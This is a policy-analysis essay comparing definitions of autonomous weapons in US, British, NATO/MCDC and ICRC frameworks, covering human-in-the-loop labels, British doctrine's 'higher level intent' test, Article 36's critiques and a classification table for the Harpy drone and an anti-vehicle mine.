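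Scharre and Horowitz point to safeguards that the label "on the loop" does not cover. Operators of the supervised weapons then in service sat in or near them and could disable them by hand if the software failed or an enemy hacked it. The weapons defended occupied bases and vehicles, and they attacked only objects, not people. These are good reasons to worry less about a Patriot battery than about an armed drone far from its base, even if someone is on the loop for both.

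It can be hard to establish whether a weapon has a human in, on or out of the loop. Some sources reported that a South Korean sentry robot could fire at people by itself under supervision, which would put the human on the loop. Others reported that a person had to authorise each shot, which would put the human in the loop.

### Policy and capability

The phrase "human in the loop" has also misled officials about American policy. Gregory Allen pointed out in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that the phrase never appears in the US directive. He was responding to officers who thought the directive required a human in the loop, including a colonel working on defences against drones, who had said in 2021 that "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack. Allen replied that the directive allowed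 the kind of autonomy the colonel thought it forbade, and even exempted it from senior review. The colonel had mistaken a description of common practice for a legal limit, and could have turned down a permitted defence as a result.

Another difficulty, which Just Security raised in 2026, is that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Anduril's Altius drone, for example, could fly a whole mission alone, which suggests an operator out of the loop. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but an operator reportedly approves each attack, which suggests one in the loop.

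Actual use can also differ from the manufacturer's description. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this.

A defender of the labels can reply that they were always meant to describe a relationship between people and a machine. If a commander changes the rules so that the Altius attacks unless someone stops it, the human moves from in the loop to on the loop, and the label should change. Scharre and Horowitz take this view when they tell readers to examine a weapon's doctrine and intended use as well as its technical specifications. MCDC's definition also allows for this view, because it lists law and policy among the things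 that determine how far people can control a function.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because some labels are more reliable than others. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has a practical reason to choose a particular radar before firing, since otherwise they will probably waste the missile. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its crew need not know of a particular radar beforehand. With a drone like the Altius, only the operator's procedures and the drone's settings keep a human in the loop, and a commander under pressure can change both.

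## How capable the machine must be: British doctrine and the line between automatic and autonomous

The loop labels describe what people can do while a weapon runs, and the American and Red Cross definitions also depend on the weapon's task. None of these requires a sophisticated machine, so a simple device can qualify if it selects and attacks targets without human help. British doctrine, by contrast, reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand what their commander wants. MCDC set a much lower threshold, the ability to adapt.

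### The British definitions of 2011

In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the UK Ministry of Defence distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It combines that understanding with what it perceives around it, and acts to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

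Suppose a commander wants a convoy to get through a valley safely. An automated drone flies the route its operator loaded and reports any vehicle that matches a stored description. An autonomous drone, in the British sense, would start from the aim of protecting the convoy and decide for itself whether to scout ahead or watch a bridge.

The British test depends entirely on the machine's abilities, whereas the American and Red Cross tests depend on whether a person intervenes. The Ministry of Defence therefore describes an aircraft that completes its whole mission, from take-off to landing, without human intervention as "fully automated" rather than autonomous. A machine with a human supervisor can still be autonomous under the British definition.

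The 2011 note raises the threshold further in explaining the definition. Autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware", and must understand a situation as well as a human does. No technology could do this in 2011, so the Ministry concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. It expected later aircraft to follow rules so complex that people would call the aircraft autonomous. They would still count as automated if someone could show that they followed rules and lacked human levels of understanding.

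Rule-following does little to separate the two classes, because every computer program follows instructions, however clever its behaviour. The distinction therefore depends almost entirely on human-level understanding, which the note gives no way to measure. Predictability is also a problem. In its later doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that a system probably becomes less predictable as its mission and surroundings become more complex. An aircraft on a long mission over a city might therefore be too unpredictable to count as "automated" but still lack anything like the understanding that "autonomous" requires.

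### A promise that forbids little

The 2017 doctrine kept both definitions. It states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, and that such weapons do not exist and are unlikely to for many years, "if at all". The commitment therefore places little restriction on what the UK can build.

The promise does not cover weapons like the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles. The Ministry of Defence counts the gun as an automated weapon because its automatic modes only destroy incoming fire within very limited parameters. Under the US directive, the same gun is an autonomous weapon system when it fires by itself under supervision. British and American officers with identical guns could therefore truthfully give opposite answers about whether their navies have autonomous weapons.

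Less than three weeks after the date on the 2011 note, Drone Wars UK (2011), a group that monitors British military drones, pointed out that many scientists and companies used "autonomous" quite differently. It suspected that the Ministry had public opinion partly in mind. The note lends this some support by advising staff that "remotely piloted aircraft" may be a better term than "unmanned aircraft" when they talk to the media, in case people worry about the level of human control. But it also gives a stronger reason for caution, that autonomous aircraft would raise moral and legal questions that automated ones do not.

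Article 36, a British organisation that seeks legal limits on weapons, found a more serious difficulty. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) compares the doctrine with a minister's assurance to Parliament in March 2013 that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". The 2011 note describes an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. Letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, would be "only a small technical step", according to the note. In the Ministry's view, this would be legal if the controlling system properly applied the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

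Such an aircraft might not need to understand its commander's intent, at least where targets are easy to recognise. The 2011 note said that "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably already achievable in uncluttered surroundings, citing data from two British missile programmes, Brimstone and ALARM. Here the note uses "autonomous" more loosely than its own definition allows, and it seems to acknowledge that a weapon could choose targets long before it became self-aware.

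The 2017 doctrine keeps the example of the searching aircraft but ends it at the attack that a human authorises, dropping the passage about the small technical step. This changes the emphasis, though the definitions stayed the same.

### What "human control" adds

The promise of human control is separate from the promise about autonomous weapons. It could be much stricter, because it applies to every British weapon, however simple, but that depends on what counts as control. For weapons with automatic modes, the Ministry of Defence says only that a person is always involved in setting the parameters.

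Article 36 objects that this is not enough, because nobody expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some of its parameters. It wants "meaningful human control" over each attack. This requires that the operator has adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a person takes a positive action to start the attack, and that those responsible are accountable for the result. Pressing a button once would not meet this standard for a long series of attacks that each needed fresh consideration.

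Elsewhere the 2017 doctrine comes closer to this position. It says that whoever is legally responsible for a long mission in a complex setting will have to supervise it throughout, and that armed systems will therefore need a two-way data link, though perhaps not a continuous one. Applied strictly, that reasoning would constrain British drones far more than the definition of autonomy does. However, the doctrine presents the link as an implication, in a passage on accountability, rather than as a formal rule.

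### MCDC's lower threshold

MCDC's definition separates autonomous functions from automated ones, which follow fixed rules and whose behaviour MCDC calls "deterministic and largely predictable". Williams describes the difference as "dynamic adaptability". The definition does not require a machine to understand anyone's purpose. A drone that plans a new route when a storm blocks the old one could therefore be navigating autonomously in MCDC's sense. Under the British definition it would still be automated, because it follows rules for replanning and does not understand the purpose of the journey.

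Williams recognised that even this lower threshold excludes most of the defence systems that people called autonomous at the time. He and the British would therefore agree that much existing equipment is not autonomous, though for different reasons.

Williams does not think the label should decide policy. He calls the difference between automatic and autonomous "almost irrelevant" for determining the right amount of human control, and keeps it mainly to explain what autonomy is. This is persuasive for a decision to use force, because a gun that follows fixed rules and a gun that adapts its rules can both kill someone without an operator's approval.

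The distinction still matters for testing. Engineers can test a function with fixed rules before anyone uses it and expect it to follow the same rules later. A function that changes its own rules in the field may do things that no test covered, so operators may need to watch it more closely or limit where it works. This is a reason to record whether a weapon adapts, but it doesn't justify exempting weapons with fixed rules.

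### Complicated automatic processes

According to Williams, an automatic system always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions, while an autonomous one may not. In a footnote he raises an objection to his own view. Engineers who cannot predict exactly what an autonomous machine will do may still know the range of possible outputs and how likely each one is, which would make the machine just a very complicated automatic process.

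He accepts that this may be right for machines that use only mathematical optimisation or random sampling, but replies that engineers are unlikely to build useful systems from those methods alone. A machine that truly governed itself would have to learn and adapt, so people could predict its overall behaviour but not its individual actions. This description of what people could predict closely follows the British definition.

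This reply fits poorly with the rest of his chapter. When Williams lists the dimensions of an autonomous agent, he gives optimisation and random search as examples of the logic it might use to generate courses of action. In his definition, learning is also only something an autonomous task "may include", whereas in the footnote he requires it.

Varying outputs are a poor test of autonomy. A drone that picks its search path with a random number generator will fly differently each time without adapting to anything. A neural network whose training has finished can give the same answer every time it receives the same picture, yet its designers may be unable to predict its answer to a new one. MCDC's phrase "deterministic and largely predictable" combines two properties that often do not occur together in modern target-recognition software.

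Scharre describes a spectrum on which people tend to call simple mechanical devices "automatic", more complex rule-based machines "automated", and machines that direct themselves or learn "autonomous". His examples are an old mechanical thermostat, a programmable one, and one that learns the household's habits. He finds "no clear boundaries" between the three, and expects people to disagree about how to classify any given machine.

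NATO's own literature supports his point. Williams reviews a four-level scale that a NATO industrial advisory group produced in 2004. Its third level is an "autonomous non-learning system", which pursues goals by following a fixed set of rules. MCDC's distinction would make such a machine automated, so two NATO-led studies a decade apart classify the same machine differently.

### The British defence of the word

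In its 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence said that no definition could satisfy every community and that its own were meant to be simple. By 2017 it was warning readers that other countries and manufacturers used the same words differently, and explaining that its own usage was tied to British policy on autonomous weapons and to its interpretation of international law. That connection to policy and law gives outsiders good reason to examine the definition.

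Wing Commander Guy Edwards, an officer at the Ministry's doctrine centre, gave a fuller defence in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, a 2013 article he wrote in a personal capacity for the RAF's journal. He argued that "autonomous" means self-governing, and that a machine somebody has programmed or sent on a mission cannot govern itself. He wrote that the Pentagon "arguably misuses" the word, and that such misuse creates public fear about new equipment. He also faulted his own centre's 2011 definition for ignoring the word's literal meaning.

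Kuptel and Williams start from the same literal meaning but advise officials to describe functions and human control instead. Edwards suggests "semi-autonomous" as a practical compromise for highly automated machines with some independence in making decisions. The US directive already uses that term in a different sense, so his suggestion would add to the confusion. He also admits that the boundary between highly automated and fully autonomous systems is getting harder to find and is not clearly established in law.

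The literal meaning of "autonomous" is reasonable English but a poor guide to which weapons need rules. If no machine that follows a human order can be autonomous, the word covers no weapon that an armed force would want, and people worried about machines choosing targets will need another word. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* makes this complaint about the 2017 doctrine, calling its definition "far-fetched". It argues that placing the problem so far in the future leaves the Ministry free to develop weapons in which software repeatedly chooses targets.

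### Changes after 2017

In 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence took up the complaint. According to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), the committee wanted a definition "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world". Definitions elsewhere varied, as Taddeo and Blanchard's collection of twelve shows, but few required anything like an understanding of intent. Members of Parliament also pressed the defence minister Mark Lancaster to amend the British definition, but the government refused.

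The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming*, a concept note from May 2018, was more flexible. According to Article 36, an annex to the note separates three senses of "autonomy". In tactical and technical discussions, even a simple mechanical device may count as autonomous. In ethical and legal discussions, the word implies agency, which no machine will have in the foreseeable future, and the annex places the official definition in this category. The third sense is relative and concerns how far a machine can accomplish a particular task. The annex describes this sense as more useful, and it is the closest to MCDC's approach. Article 36 welcomed the change but called it "subtle", because the Ministry had neither withdrawn nor replaced the official definition.

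The Ministry's June 2022 policy on military AI instead required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon live or setting its parameters beforehand. This requirement applies to simple and sophisticated machines alike, and in that respect answers the critics. But "context-appropriate" is about as vague as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive. In December 2023 a second Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

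The armed forces began to use "autonomous" much as everyone else does. The 2018 concept note had observed that people expanded the "A" in RAS as either "automated" or "autonomous". In January 2022 the British Army (2022) called its plans an approach to "Robotics and Autonomous Systems". The RAF has a strategy for "autonomous collaborative platforms" and describes the technologies as "ready now", though under the 2017 definition they would have been many years away.

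The UK government has since withdrawn the Ministry of Defence's 2017 publication, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, whose page lists *UK Air Power* as its replacement. Anyone who quotes the "higher-level intent" test should therefore give its date and not present it as the whole of current British policy.

### One drone and one mine

The Israeli Harpy is a drone that hunts for enemy radars and dives into them. According to Scharre, Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, China and India by 2015. He lists it among a few exceptions to the general pattern of people choosing each specific target, and notes that the US Department of Defense and the ICRC call weapons of this type autonomous.

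The anti-vehicle mine in the comparison is the basic kind that explodes under a vehicle's weight. The MCDC and British entries for both weapons are inferences from the definitions, because neither body classified these weapons in its definitional texts. The Harpy's position in Scharre's scheme is also an inference, and it depends on whether anyone can call the weapon off.

| Framework | Harpy | Anti-vehicle mine |
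|---|---|---|
| MCDC | Automated if it only compares signals with fixed parameters; autonomous if it also adapts its search to the unexpected | Automatic; a purely mechanical fuse has no computer program, which autonomous functioning requires |
| US directive | Autonomous weapon system, because the operator chooses a class of target and the weapon chooses the radar | Outside the directive |
| British doctrine of 2011 and 2017 | Automated, because it follows rules and does not understand intent | Automated at most |
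| ICRC | Autonomous weapon | Rudimentary autonomous weapon |
| Scharre | Out of the loop if nobody can stop it after launch; rule-based; selects and destroys radars | Out of the loop once armed; simple and mechanical; destroys vehicles |

Britain's Ministry of Defence does not class a system as an unmanned aircraft if its main purpose is to deliver a warhead and it is not designed to be recovered. The Harpy fits that description, so it would probably count as a missile, and the definition of an automated system may not cover it because that definition was written for "the unmanned aircraft context". The mine is even further from that context, although the 2018 annex would allow someone to call it autonomous in a tactical discussion.

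The Ministry could therefore have bought the Harpy in 2017 without breaking its promise about autonomous weapons. The purchase would have been consistent with its promise of human control only if choosing the search area and the type of radar before launch counts as enough control.

If engineers gave the Harpy software that understood why its commander wanted the radars destroyed, and could break off when it found one beside a hospital, the weapon might be safer for civilians. But it would also be much closer to the class that the UK had promised not to develop. General-purpose AI models can already take an aim in ordinary language and work out steps towards it, so such software is less distant than the doctrine assumed. A threshold based on understanding restricts the more capable version of a weapon but not the cruder one, even though the cruder one may be more likely to hit the wrong target.
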